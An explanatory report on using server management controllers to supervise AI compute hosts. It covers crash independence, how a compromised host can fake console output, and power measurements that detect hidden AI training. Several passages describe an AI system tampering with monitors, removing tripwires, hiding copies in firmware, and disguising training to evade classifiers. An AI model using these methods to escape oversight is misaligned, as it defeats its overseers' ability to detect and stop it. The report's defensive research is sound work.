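# Out-of-band hardware control channels for supervising AI compute hosts

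## What an out-of-band channel is and why it might help people supervise AI hosts

Most servers contain two computers. The larger one, the host, consists of the processors, memory and disks that run the owner's workloads. In an AI server, the host also includes accelerators, which are chips (usually GPUs) that do most of an AI model's computation. The smaller one is the management controller, usually called the baseboard management controller (BMC), a chip on the server board with its own memory, network connection and software. An operator in another building can use the BMC to view the host's screen, type on its keyboard, attach a disk and switch the power on or off.

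A connection of this kind is called an out-of-band channel. It lets people observe and command a host without going through the host operating system, the software (usually Linux) that controls the host and starts its workloads. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) described BMCs as trusted components that operate separately from the operating system and allow remote control "even when the system is shut down".

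Operators ordinarily use an out-of-band controller for maintenance. Cloudflare's *Introducing the Project Argus Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module design specification* (2023) lists its usual jobs as power, sensors, firmware updates, event logs and error reports, and notes that virtually every server product has such a controller. The list doesn't include AI supervision, but the controller is a second computer on the same board that people can reach without going through the first. That gives anyone worried about an AI workload crashing its machine, or taking control of it, an obvious reason to consider the controller.

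### Inside an AI server

One example is NVIDIA's DGX B200, a server for training and running large models. *NVIDIA DGX B200*, a certification page for the Linux system Ubuntu, lists two Intel processors, eight NVIDIA GPUs and a modest graphics device from ASPEED, which makes management controllers. Supermicro, a server manufacturer, lists ASPEED chips in every generation of its boards from X10 to X14, each with its own memory, gigabit Ethernet and simple graphics. The host's display usually comes from this chip and not from any of the GPUs. Ubuntu's fuller hardware listing for the DGX B200 also includes a virtual network adapter and a virtual card reader from American Megatrends, a firmware company. Management controllers present virtual devices of this kind to their hosts.

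The controller is itself a full computer. Supermicro's *BMC Server Management Feature Guide* (2022) notes that it has an operating system and a network stack, and that attackers could exploit both. Server makers sell it under their own brand names, which can hide how similar the products are. HPE's iLO, Dell's iDRAC and Lenovo's XCC are all BMCs, according to the storage company Qumulo.

Operators reach the controllers over a management network. Qumulo tells customers to wire every management port to a dedicated switch, so that they can still reach the controllers if the data network fails. AI clusters do the same. In its deployment guide for groups of B200 servers, NVIDIA assigns eight ports on each machine to the fast network that connects the GPUs, and puts the management controller on a separate out-of-band network.

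### One keystroke and one picture

Suppose an operator wants to type a single letter on a DGX B300, the B200's successor. Following NVIDIA's *Connecting to DGX B300*, she opens the management controller's network address in a browser, logs in with the controller's own password and clicks a button to launch the remote console, which carries the host's screen, keyboard and mouse over a network.

In OpenBMC, an open-source firmware for management controllers, her browser sends the key press across the management network to a web server on the controller, which relays it to a small program called obmc-ikvm (other firmware will differ in the details). A tutorial by the developer michaeltien8901 shows these steps in the same order. According to OpenBMC's description, the program then passes the key to the host as input from a USB device. The host operating system has no special software for this.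 It registers a USB keyboard named "Virtual Keyboard and Mouse" and handles the letter as it would one typed on a physical keyboard.

A program on the host then draws the letter on the display. Circuitry in the controller captures the host's graphics output and compresses it into JPEG images, which obmc-ikvm sends out in the format of VNC, a common remote-display system. The letter then appears in the operator's browser. This uses little bandwidth. James (2018), in *[RFC] IKVM prototype with only video*, reported 24 frames a second over about 2.8 megabits per second, with images of roughly 15 kilobytes each, although his prototype could only show a login screen because keyboard input didn't work yet. The ASPEED chips can reduce the bandwidth further with a modified JPEG method that compresses across several frames, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *ASPEED video driver* (2022).

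On this round trip, the host's operating system accepts the key and one of its programs draws the letter. The controller does the rest. "Out-of-band" therefore describes only the path, not the content. The picture reaches the operator without the operating system's cooperation, but the operating system's programs still drew it, so whoever controls the operating system controls what the picture shows.

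The same USB method gives the operator a virtual disk (also called virtual media), which is a disk image that the controller presents to the host as a plugged-in USB drive. Lenovo's *BMC features* lists CDs, DVDs and USB keys among the media an operator can redirect this way. People use these features to install operating systems, which shows that the features don't need a working one on the host. In Cisco's guide, the administrator of a new GPU server signs in to the BMC, checks the remote console and the virtual media, updates the firmware and then installs Ubuntu from a disk image elsewhere on the network.

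The abbreviation "KVM" has two unrelated meanings. In hardware manuals, "KVM" or "KVM over IP" means the remote console, and the letters stand for keyboard, video and mouse. In Linux, KVM is the Kernel-based Virtual Machine, a virtual machine system, and AI developers use virtual machines to confine untrusted programs. A sandbox that "runs on KVM" uses the virtual machine system, which the host operating system provides, not the remote console.

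### In-band tools and the four forms of the channel

Most administrators first turn to SSH (secure shell), an encrypted text login over the network. SSH is in-band because the program that accepts the login, and every program whose output comes back, is part of the host operating system or runs on it. In NVIDIA's instructions for the B300, the remote console connects through the BMC port, while SSH connects to the operating system through an ordinary network port. If the operating system freezes, SSH stops working, and if an intruder has altered the operating system, an SSH session returns only what the alterations allow. Screen-sharing programs have the same weaknesses.

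The management controller is the most important out-of-band channel for AI because it is already inside the servers. It provides access to the screen, keyboard, disk, sensors and power controls in one place. NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)* shows a menu with all of these for the B300, plus basic information on each GPU. An SSH login gives far more detail about the running software, and most operators would prefer it on a healthy machine.

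Business PCs have a similar feature in Intel's Active Management Technology (AMT), firmware that Intel supplies in vPro-branded computers. Intel's *Creating a KVM connection* describes a remote console that needs no extra equipment and works when the operating system is not running or the machine is asleep. Someone has to enable and configure it first, and PCs with Intel's cheaper "Standard Manageability" lack the console. Since AI clusters consist of servers, AMT probably matters only for the occasional researcher's workstation, where it stays available through a crash or reboot, unlike screen sharing.

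A third option is an external box that plugs into the host's video output and a USB port and does the same job as the controller's console. *I tested every IP KVM in my Homelab* (Geerling, 2026) reviews about a dozen, with networked models priced from roughly $60 to $500. Geerling wants one because SSH and screen sharing don't work once a computer has locked up or been turned off. Such a box does not necessarily control the power. Several models need an additional board wired to the host's power-button pins, and one manufacturer sells a small motorised device that presses the button. The box shares no chip with the server, and its owner can replace it without touching the server board. In principle, an external box could use the display socket and USB port on the front of the B300, which are there for a local monitor and keyboard. Geerling also warns readers to treat any such device as an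 open door into the network.

The oldest form is the serial console, a text-only line. The host's firmware and operating system write messages to a serial port, and a separate device or the management controller relays them to the operator and sends typed commands back. The console can't show graphics or, by itself, switch the host's power. Text is easy to store and search, and a failing kernel can often still write a few last lines to the port after network logins have stopped working. The operating system writes to the port only if someone has configured it to.

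Intel's *What Is Out-of-Band Management (OOBM)?* treats the band as the company's main network, so any separate network path counts as out-of-band. By that definition, an SSH login over a separate cable qualifies, even though it fails as soon as the operating system does. Intel distinguishes software-based from hardware-based out-of-band management, and only the hardware-based kind is relevant to supervising a host that nobody can trust. Conversely, AMT can use the same office network as everything else, yet it bypasses the operating system.

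### IPMI and Redfish

Two standards govern how operators send commands to a management controller. The older is IPMI, the Intelligent Platform Management Interface. Dell, HP, Intel and NEC announced version 2.0 in February 2004, and Intel (2004) presented it as a way to manage servers from different makers in the same way. The revision history published by Intel (2015) ends in April 2015. In Intel's *Joint Message from the IPMI Promoters* (2020), the companies behind the standard told buyers to expect no further updates and to consider a more modern and secure alternative, such as Redfish. (Intel's page dates the message to June 2020, but Firmware Security's blog post *IPMI Promoters* (2019) had already reproduced it in March 2019.) Redfish was released in August 2015 by DMTF, an industry association. InfoQ's *Redfish* (2015) explained that a client uses ordinary web requests to read and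 change a server's settings, and triggers operations such as a system reset as "actions". This makes it easy to write a program that checks thousands of controllers in turn. DMTF's *Redfish Specification* (2025) covers most data centre equipment, and in October 2025 DMTF listed GPUs, power and cooling among the things Redfish manages. The B300's controller still accepts IPMI as well as Redfish.

### From repair tool to supervision

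Out-of-band channels are relevant to AI containment, the practice of running a possibly dangerous AI system behind barriers while people test it. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) argues that disconnecting the machine from the internet does nothing to protect the integrity of the tests, the monitoring systems, or the hardware against lasting modification. A disconnected AI system could still tamper with a monitor that runs on the same machine. The paper raises the same problem for tripwires, programs that shut an AI system down when they detect something suspicious, because a system with full control of its hardware could bypass or remove them.

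They then sorted remedies by what researchers would tolerate. Light containment, such as firewalls and virtual machines, is cheap and convenient. Heavy containment is meant to hold even a superintelligent system, for instance by limiting its output to a few yes-or-no answers, but few developers in a race would accept the burden. They placed measures with modest overheads in between, including "real-time external redundant supervision", which they wanted developers to test with varied drills. They pictured a cluster of hosts in one data centre, each with a highly privileged enforcer alongside the untrusted AI process.

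Babcock and colleagues did not mention management controllers, but extending their proposal to the BMC is a natural inference. A BMC is already on each board, is highly privileged, works in real time, and adds redundancy as long as operators also keep their in-band monitoring. How "external" it is seems much less clear, because it sits outside the host operating system but on the same circuit board. Babcock and colleagues also list hiding dormant copies of itself in device firmware among the things an unsafe AI system might try, and a BMC runs on firmware. The US National Security Agency (NSA) calls that firmware "highly privileged" and warns that attackers can use it to control a server while bypassing the usual security tools, so the controller's features attract intruders as well as supervisors.

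Supervision means being able to do three things: notice that a workload is doing something wrong, understand enough about it to decide what to do, and stop it. A program may do the noticing, since nobody can watch thousands of screens. The claim that people can supervise AI hosts through an out-of-band channel then rests on five premises:

1. The channel works when the host has crashed, meaning that its operating system has stopped responding with no one intending it.
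2. The channel shows what the AI workload is doing.
3. Commands through the channel take effect without the host's help.
4. A compromised host, meaning one whose operating system is under the control of an intruder or of an AI system acting outside its permission, cannot take over the management controller.
5. No one except the authorised operators can command the controller.

The conclusion needs all of them. Without the first, the channel fails in the situation it exists for. If the channel works but shows only a login prompt, the operator can cut the power but can't tell when she should. If commands depend on the host to carry them out, an operator who understands the problem may still be unable to stop it. If the host can take over the controller, the operator can't rely on what the channel shows or on her commands taking effect, and she may not know that this has happened. If a stranger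 on the network can command the controller, the channel gives that stranger remote control of the host.

More modest conclusions depend on fewer premises. An operator who only wants to restart a frozen server does not need the second premise, and the fourth hardly matters when nobody on the host is trying to interfere. Decades of maintenance work give good reason to trust the channel in that everyday case, but much less reason to trust it on a compromised host. Intel tells customers that hardware-based management gives access to a PC even when a cyberattack has compromised it, but this is a vendor's claim about reaching a machine whose operating system is not working properly. It does not settle whether an attacker who controls the operating system could reach the management hardware from the host, and the definition of an out-of-band channel does not rule that out. DMTF designed Redfish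 for in-band as well as out-of-band access, so the standard allows software on the host to send requests to the controller meant to monitor that host.

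## What still works when the host crashes

The first premise is that the channel works when the host has crashed. A software failure such as a crash of the host operating system should not affect the controller, because the controller is a separate computer. But the two computers share power, a circuit board, usually some network equipment, and the people who run them, so a problem with any of these could affect both.

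Independence is better treated as a matter of degree. A controller is independent of its host with respect to a particular fault if that fault stops the host but leaves the controller running. The controller is more independent overall when such faults cause a larger share of the host's outages. An operator should therefore ask how often the controller is down *when the host is down*, which can be far more often than it is down overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller is down for one hour in every thousand. If it shared nothing with its host, it would be down in about one host outage in a thousand. But if one host outage in ten comes from a rack power failure that also stops the controller, it will be down in at least one in ten, however well it is built.

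### NIST's definition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers out-of-band channels under SC-37 in its catalogue of security measures, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. These channels include local access that uses no network, network paths physically separate from those carrying operational traffic, and non-electronic paths such as the US Postal Service. A management network with its own cables and switches fits this definition, and so does a technician's hands-on access to the machine. NIST mainly intends these channels for delivering sensitive items such as passwords, encryption keys and updates.

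NIST reasons that out-of-band channels lack the vulnerabilities of in-band ones, so a failure of the in-band channel will not affect them. This is nearly true by definition if the channels are completely separate, but it is an assumption if a network is only labelled "out-of-band", and Facebook found in 2021 that the assumption can be wrong. NIST is more cautious elsewhere in the catalogue. In SC-47, it claims only that alternate communications paths reduce the risk of one incident affecting every path. In an addition to SC-32, it warns that privileged functions in a single physical domain may be a single point of failure, and a controller on the same board as its host looks like an example.

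Few organisations have to apply SC-37. CSF Tools' *SC-37* shows the control in none of NIST's baselines, which are sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. It is also in none of the baselines in *System and Communications Protection* from FedRAMP, the US programme that vets cloud services for government use.

### What the host and the controller share

A server's power supply delivers a small standby current whenever it has mains power. The controller runs on that current, so it works even when the host is switched off. If the rack loses mains power, the controller and the host both stop. They also share the board and its cooling, so a short circuit or a coolant leak could destroy both.

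Some servers let the controller use one of the host's own network ports. This saves a cable, but one bad port then cuts off both the host and the controller, and the controller becomes reachable from whatever else is on that network. A dedicated port removes this dependence but can still fail by itself. Broadcom's *BMC management network port link down* describes a controller that briefly lost its link while the host's ordinary network ports recorded no interruption. The management switches may also connect to the rest of the company through the same routers as everything else.

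Logging in to a controller can also depend on shared systems. Large operators often have their controllers check passwords against a central login server. If that server or the name service used to find it has crashed, staff may be unable to log in even though the controller is working. A local emergency password on each controller avoids this problem, provided that staff can reach the place where they keep it. If only three people hold the passwords and the outage starts at four in the morning, nobody can use the channel until one of them wakes up.

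### Four kinds of crash

A kernel panic happens when the kernel, the core of the operating system, detects an error that it can't safely continue from. It prints a report and stops, or restarts after a delay if an administrator has configured one. The controller still captures the display, so an operator who opens the remote console may find the end of the report on the screen. The earlier lines, which are often the useful ones, may have scrolled away, but a recording of the serial console will probably include them. Typing is mostly useless because no program is left to receive the keys. The operator can still reset the host, watch it start, and boot it from a virtual disk if the installed system won't come up. Intel's *Remote Access with KVM over IP* describes rebuilding PCs from a remote image in the same way.

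When a server freezes, the operating system stops responding without reporting an error, and the controller keeps transmitting the last picture in graphics memory. A frozen server can therefore look identical to an idle one at a login prompt. The operator can press a key and see whether anything changes, or look for a clock or a blinking cursor. Neither check is conclusive, because the part of the system that handles the keyboard may still work while the rest is stuck.

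A watchdog is more dependable. It is a countdown timer, often in the management controller, that a small program on the host has to keep restarting. If the program stops, the timer runs out and the controller can reset the host automatically. However, the reset usually wipes the memory that might have explained the freeze. And if the timer hasn't run out, that only shows that the small program is running, while the AI workload may have stopped hours ago.

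**Accelerator failure with a healthy operating system.** The remote console looks normal in this case, and the best evidence is in-band. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 55 days on 63 servers with 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The operators detected failures mainly through XID codes, fault numbers that NVIDIA's driver writes to the host kernel's log. The failures apparently include two cases of a GPU dropping out and two of an unreachable machine, with each type making up 11.8% of the total. An unreachable machine has not necessarily crashed. An earlier classification, which the study uses for comparison, defines this category as a failure of SSH or a virtual machine service, and a remote console would then still show a normal login prompt.

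Operators can recover from many of these failures without the controller. According to figures collected in *Leto* (2026), they could simply restart training on the same hardware after 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and after 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs. These figures differ too much for either to be treated as typical. In the 32,000-GPU training run analysed in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), GPU memory faults caused 22.9% of the unexpected interruptions and system reboots caused only 5.6%.

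Some failures produce no crash. *Mycroft* (2025) uses the term "gray failures" for cases where training halts with no obvious alert and the GPUs may sit idle until somebody notices. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an example in which failed network cards showed up as hung jobs. An operator watching the remote console would see nothing wrong.

**Loss of board power.** If the host's main supply fails but standby power remains, the controller can record the fault and try to switch the host back on. If the board loses all power, the controller shuts down too, and the operator's connection times out, as it would if the management switch had failed. The operator can check whether other servers in the rack respond, query the rack's power strip if it is networked, or send someone to look.

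### When the controller itself hangs

The controller can also hang while the host is fine. According to *BMC Not Responding*, a page from a server manual on ManualsLib, the operator then can't switch the host on or off, restart it, or get information about its health.

One possible cause is a stuck sensor bus. Controllers commonly read sensors over I2C, a bus whose chips share a clock wire and a data wire. If a reset interrupts a transfer while a chip is pulling the data wire low to send a 0, the chip may keep holding it low while waiting for clock pulses that never come, which prevents every other chip on the bus from communicating. The controller then can't read any sensor on that bus, and if one of its programs waits for a reading without a time limit, that program hangs.

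The standard repair is to pulse the clock wire until the chip releases the data wire. Folkesson's *I2C Bus Recovery*, which covers I2C in general, describes a function that sends up to nine pulses, enough for a full byte, and checks the data wire after each one. If the chip has released the wire, the function sends a stop signal and the bus is free. If nine pulses don't help, it returns an error. For management controllers, a patent application, *Bus Hang Detection and Find Out* (European Patent Office, 2018), proposes a separate watchdog circuit that detects a failed bus and resets the chips on it where it can.

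A watchdog can also restart the controller when the controller's own software hangs. NetApp's *E-Series BMC unresponsive and might trigger false positive hardware alerts* includes the log of a storage system whose controller stopped responding and was back 62 seconds later. Such an episode can also set off false alarms, for example about a failed fan. A program that supervises hosts through their controllers would have to distinguish these alarms from real faults.

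If a hung controller doesn't restart automatically, someone may have to reset it by hand. Intel's *How to Resolve BMC Hang Issue?* suggests a reset through the controller's web page, which works only if the page still responds. Otherwise, someone has to unplug the server's power cable and plug it back in after 20 seconds, which also stops the host. According to ManualsLib, many controllers have their own reset button, but someone has to be in the room to press it. NVIDIA publishes similar workarounds for its BlueField network cards, which have their own management controller. After a failed firmware update, one chip on the card can stay in a "pending" state until the operator either power-cycles the card with the host off or sends that chip a reset command through Redfish.

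Restarting a controller can disrupt the host. Camuso, in *ipmi:watchdog*, proposed a fix to the Linux driver for the controller's watchdog because a controller reset at the wrong moment could make the host kernel panic or leave a process blocked. In a test on a Dell server, reported in the kernel mailing-list thread *ipmi*, newer driver code returned an error instead of waiting indefinitely, but the host's watchdog program responded to the error by shutting down and rebooting the host. Resetting the controller therefore still took down a healthy host, and in a tightly synchronised training job, losing one host can interrupt all the others.

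Dell's notice *Data Domain* explains that the controller in Data Domain storage systems monitors temperatures, fans and voltages. According to the Chinese version, *Data Domain:警报*, if the controller stops responding, the system may keep running normally, lose its sensor readings, or sometimes begin to shut itself down.

### Facebook's outage of October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook (now Meta) went offline for about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022). In the account Facebook published the next day (Facebook, 2021), someone doing routine maintenance issued a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the company's private network between its data centres. The command took down every connection on the backbone. An auditing tool should have blocked it but had a bug. Facebook had also designed its name servers, which translate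 web names into network addresses, to withdraw from the internet whenever they lost contact with the data centres. They did so, and many of the internal tools that engineers would have used to investigate stopped working.

Facebook reported that the out-of-band network was down as well but didn't explain why. That network may have run partly over the same backbone, or needed the missing name service or a login server that nobody could reach. Any of these would fit the facts, and a dedicated port on the server wouldn't remove any of these shared dependencies.

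Engineers had to travel to the data centres and use what NIST calls local access. This worked, but slowly. Security measures delayed them at the entrance and again at the machines, which Facebook had designed to be hard to modify even for someone with physical access. Facebook considered the delay acceptable in exchange for better security the rest of the time. A developer trying to stop an AI workload might disagree, since an hour's delay at the entrance could matter much more, although the same measures also keep out intruders.

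Facebook had run drills for losing a data centre and a whole region, but never the entire backbone. Babcock and colleagues wanted developers to test external supervision with varied drills. An obvious one is to disconnect the main network, including the name service and login servers, and check whether anyone can still get into a controller.

### The CrowdStrike crash of July 2024

In the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, hosts crashed while networks mostly kept working. CrowdStrike's security software for Windows includes a kernel driver that loads early in startup. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new configuration file, sent out that day, that required the software to check a 21st input value when it had only 20. The software read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. More than 8 million machines went into reboot loops, according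 to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

A machine that crashes during startup doesn't stay up long enough for an administrator to log in and repair it. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) told customers to reboot first, preferably on a wired connection, so the machine might download the corrected file before crashing again. If that failed, they had to start Windows in Safe Mode or its recovery environment, two ways to access a system that won't start normally.

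With a remote console, an operator can do this work from her desk. She can see the crash screen, restart the server, choose the recovery environment and type the repair. If the machine doesn't have a management controller or something similar, somebody has to go to it. The operator may also need a recovery key if the disk is encrypted, and she can't get it if the only copy is on another crashed server. By 29 July, the number of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. That figure covers all kinds of Windows machine, so it doesn't show how much management controllers contributed to the recovery.

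AI servers usually run Linux, so this file would not have affected them. But they also run kernel drivers, including GPU drivers, and an operator who installs a faulty driver on every host at once could cause the same kind of loop.

No operator of a GPU cluster seems to have published a comparable account in 2025 or 2026. The closest is in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which describes servers crashing and becoming unreachable without warning. It attributes most of these failures to power faults, which the server provider fixed promptly. If those faults also cut standby power, the controllers went down with their hosts and the out-of-band channel was unavailable. If only the main supply failed, the controllers may have helped the provider fix the faults quickly. Where in the power system the faults occurred therefore matters a good deal for the first premise.

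### Do controllers fail along with their servers?

Vertiv's *When BMC fails* argues that a baseboard management controller (BMC) shares hardware, a power supply and often a network with its host, so "the management tool fails alongside the device it's supposed to rescue". Vertiv considers this an inconvenience with 50 servers and a systemic weakness with 500 to 5,000, the size of a modern AI training cluster. It recommends separate serial console servers instead, which it also sells.

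Vertiv is right that a power fault can take out both the host and its controller, and that corrupted firmware can disable the controller. Its claim that a kernel panic can make a controller unreachable is much less convincing, because the controller doesn't run on the host's kernel. A misconfigured switch could cut off a serial console server as easily as a controller, unless the operator gives the console server its own network, which she could also do for the controllers. A console server on separate power keeps running when a rack loses power, but the servers connected to it then can't send it anything. Vertiv's figure that organisations with such consoles resolve "up to 60%" of incidents in under 15 minutes is a sales claim with no lower bound.

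Failure rates from operators would be better evidence. For hosts, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78% of them from hardware. At that rate, a cluster of 5,000 servers would have about 11.5 interruptions a day. If even a tenth of these also left the controller unreachable, a technician would have to walk to a rack about once a day. There seems to be no published rate for controllers. Cloudflare's *Is this thing on?* mentions "various challenges" in running OpenBMC across its global fleet, which at least confirms that an experienced operator has had to fix its controllers. An operator could measure its own rate fairly easily by having a program contact every controller once a minute, then counting how many failed to respond when their hosts went down.

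## What an operator can see through the channel

The second premise is that the controller, besides staying up through every crash, shows the operator something about the AI workload. This premise is weaker than the first because the host produces most of what comes through the channel.

### How the controller gets the picture

The management controller presents a simple graphics device to the host over PCIe, the connection servers use for add-in cards. The host operating system loads a driver for it, as it would for any display adapter. The Linux source file *ASPEED GFX Driver* distinguishes this host driver, called ast, from another driver that runs on the controller itself. The host driver draws into the controller's memory. Intel's *TA-1125* (2017) describes a fault in which the host driver couldn't reach part of that memory and stalled. The local display failed, but the server's performance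 was unaffected.

The controller captures the screen image after the host has drawn it. *Add Aspeed Video Engine driver* (James, 2018) provides a Linux driver for this step. The driver detects the resolution of the host's output, then has the chip capture and compress one frame. When the chip signals completion, the driver passes the image on and starts the next frame. If the host changes resolution, the driver resets the capture circuitry and begins again. The driver accepts images of up to 1,920 by 1,200 pixels, the size Supermicro also lists for its boards.

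The driver copies pixels without any information about which program drew them. The controller can establish fairly little by itself: whether the host is sending a picture, and how large it is. OpenBMC's history of the driver includes a status report with the state of the signal, the width and height, and the time per frame. The developers also had to silence the many warnings that appeared whenever the host was off.

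Some controllers do not provide video. A product table under ASPEED's name lists the AST2620 and AST2720 without graphics or a remote console, which would leave the operator with only serial text. An external box is an alternative on some machines, and Geerling notes that it can capture video from a GPU instead of the built-in graphics. That works for a workstation, but data-centre accelerators such as the B200 have no display socket.

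### False displays

Lenovo describes its remote console as "completely secured (authenticated or encrypted)". Encryption protects the picture on its way from the controller to the operator's browser, but it doesn't ensure that the picture was accurate when the controller captured it. An intruder who controls the host operating system can display an ordinary login prompt with the right host name while the accelerators run something else.

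This follows from the design, but there seems to be no published case of anyone doing it. An intruder would rarely need to, because the genuine screen of a Linux server normally shows a login prompt whether its accelerators are idle or training a model.

The operator can't tell whether a login prompt is genuine by typing into it. A false prompt can respond to keys like a real one, and any password she enters there goes to the intruder. Even if she logs in to the real system, she sees the output of programs that the intruder may have altered. Restarting the host through the controller helps a little, because the first screens then come from the host's startup firmware, which an intruder who controls only the operating system can't change. But once the altered operating system has loaded, it can display the false prompt again.

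Serial text has the same weakness, but it has an advantage if a separate machine records it. An intruder who takes over the host can write anything to the serial line from then on, but can't erase what the recorder has already stored. The recording is therefore reasonable evidence of how the host behaved before the break-in, and sometimes of the break-in itself.

### Who produces each kind of evidence

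The screen is only one of several things that the channel carries, and the host has less influence over some of the others.

| Evidence | Who produces it | What a compromised host could do |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Host operating system and its programs | Draw anything |
| Serial text | Host firmware and operating system | Write anything, or stop writing, but not change lines that another machine has recorded |
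| Disk contents | Host | Alter or delete files before anyone reads them |
| Board temperatures, fan speeds | Sensors wired to the controller | Change the true value by changing its workload |
| Processor, accelerator and power-supply readings | Firmware on those parts | Change the true value, or falsify the reading if it can alter that firmware |
| Event log | Controller and host | Add misleading entries |

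An operator can start the host from a virtual disk and read the files on the installed disk as the host left them, if that disk is unencrypted or she has the key. Restarting erases whatever was in memory.

*Cnuas* (2026), an emulated AI server rack that runs OpenBMC firmware, shows how one command can return both stronger and weaker evidence. When an operator tells the controller to switch on a host, the controller changes the voltage on a control wire and gets two signals back. One is "power good", an electrical signal that the supply is working. The other is the state of the host's startup self-test, which on a real server comes from the host's firmware. A host with altered firmware could report a normal self-test, but producing the "power good" signal with the power off would be much harder.

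Temperature readings also come from a mix of sources. The controller reads sensors soldered to the board directly, but it gets a processor's internal temperature from the processor itself. Supermicro's description of its X10 controller includes PECI, a connection that carries temperature readings from Intel processors. An accelerator's temperature readings come from its own firmware.

Resistance to faking matters most for power, the most informative of the physical readings. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) compared measurements that could support an AI developer's claims about its computing. They considered power hard to falsify without physical changes to the equipment. But they warned that readings from the plug-in module that carries the management controller on some newer servers may be easier to spoof, because the module is not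 on the main data path. Although the current in a cable is hard to fake, its reading passes through the firmware of two or three chips on its way to the operator, which gives an attacker more places to change it.

An operator reading the event log has to work out where each entry came from. *Tools and Techniques for Managing Clusters for SciDAC Lattice QCD at Fermilab* describes controllers in a physics cluster that monitor their nodes and log events autonomously. But IPMI also lets software on the host add log entries through its interface to the controller. An entry about a failed fan probably came from the controller, and one about an orderly shutdown of the operating system probably came from the host, but a compromised host could have written either.

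### Why the console says little about a model

An AI model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, are in the accelerators' memory and don't appear on the console. Its prompts, replies and tool calls (requests for another program to do something, such as search the web or run a command) also pass through memory and may end up in the application's logs, but they appear on the console only if somebody prints them there.

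At five seconds per screen, reading the full memory of one B200 as text on a screen would take over a year and a half. If each character is 8 pixels wide and 16 tall, a screen of 1,920 by 1,200 pixels holds 240 columns and 75 rows, or 18,000 characters. At one byte per character, that is 18 kilobytes. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) lists 192 gigabytes of memory for one B200, more than ten million times as much.

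That comparison overstates the problem, because most of the memory holds weights, which nobody can read as text. A supervisor would mainly want the prompts, replies and tool calls, but even these can easily exceed what a screen can show. Suppose a host serves many users at once and generates 10,000 tokens a second in total (an invented rate). At about four characters a token, the text would fill two screens every second.

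An operator with a password can also log in through the console, list the running programs and open the application's logs. The second premise therefore holds in a limited sense on a healthy host, but everything she reads this way comes from the host operating system, as it would over SSH.

### Telling training from inference by hardware measurements

Physical measurements avoid some of this dependence. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) set out to identify the programs running on a whole rack of a computing cluster with a single power sensor, where a comparable method had needed a meter for each machine. Researchers have since asked only whether AI accelerators are training a model or running inference (using a finished model to produce output), because many proposals for regulating AI would restrict large training runs, which a regulator would need some way to detect.

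Training and inference both include a forward pass, which runs data through the model to produce an output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text, according to Rahman and Tajdari. After the backward pass, an optimizer update changes the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this update made training stand out most, since it draws less power than the other steps. Training on a large cluster also makes the whole site's power draw rise and fall about once a second, because the accelerators compute together and then exchange results at lower power.

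These differences seem to be enough to identify training when nobody tries to hide it. Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings a second apart, including power, temperature and memory use, from nine NVIDIA GPU models over 1,404 runs. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. On GPU models that were not in its training data, it was at least 99.4% accurate for undisguised workloads. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings at ten million samples a second. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for language models that were not in the classifier's training data.

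*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests detection from much further away, at the electricity meter of a simulated data centre. Its method follows the rhythm of training even as it drifts, and found at least 96% of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The simulated training rhythm came from a published model of AI power use, but the researchers had to construct the inference workload and had no measurements to check it against. Because the method detects the rhythm rather than the training itself, another program with a similar cycle could trigger it.

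Deliberate disguise makes detection harder in all three studies. In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. In the last round, the disguised workload could use a copy of the classifier. It trained only while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30%, and switched to other work when the probability rose. Such disguises evaded the previous classifier up to 94% of the time. After retraining on similar disguises, the classifier caught 43–87% of those it had not seen. But it detected disguises spread across several GPUs at least 99.6% of the time, and large-scale training needs many GPUs.

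Of the four disguises Gargiulo and Kulp tried, the hardest to detect mixed ordinary inference with occasional updates to a small set of added weights (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA). Their classifier caught it 48–88% of the time when trained only on other disguises. Adding a rule based on the dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%, but they designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so it may work less well on a new one. The four disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

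Kimpson and colleagues found that only one of eight strategies for hiding training was effective, which was to vary the work in each training step by extreme amounts. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a test that accumulated evidence over a whole day still detected 87% of those runs. In a trial with a small language model, the disguise needed 93% more computation to reach the same result as normal training. A battery or similar store between the accelerators and the meter could flatten the rhythm in power draw without slowing training, and a data centre might install one anyway to protect the electricity grid.

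These costs would discourage a company that has to pay for its own secret training run. They are less of a deterrent to an intruder or an AI system using someone else's accelerators without permission. Either might accept a run that takes twice as long because the owner is paying, although a longer run also gives the owner more time to notice.

### Would it work through a management controller?

None of the three studies took its measurements through a management controller. Rahman and Tajdari used NVML, an NVIDIA monitoring library that runs on the host, and stated that their result holds only if the hardware prevents tampering with the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that whoever controls the host's software could invent those readings or replay old ones from a permitted workload. A controller can get some of the same figures without going through the host operating system, which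 removes the easiest form of forgery, but it may get fewer of them and less often.

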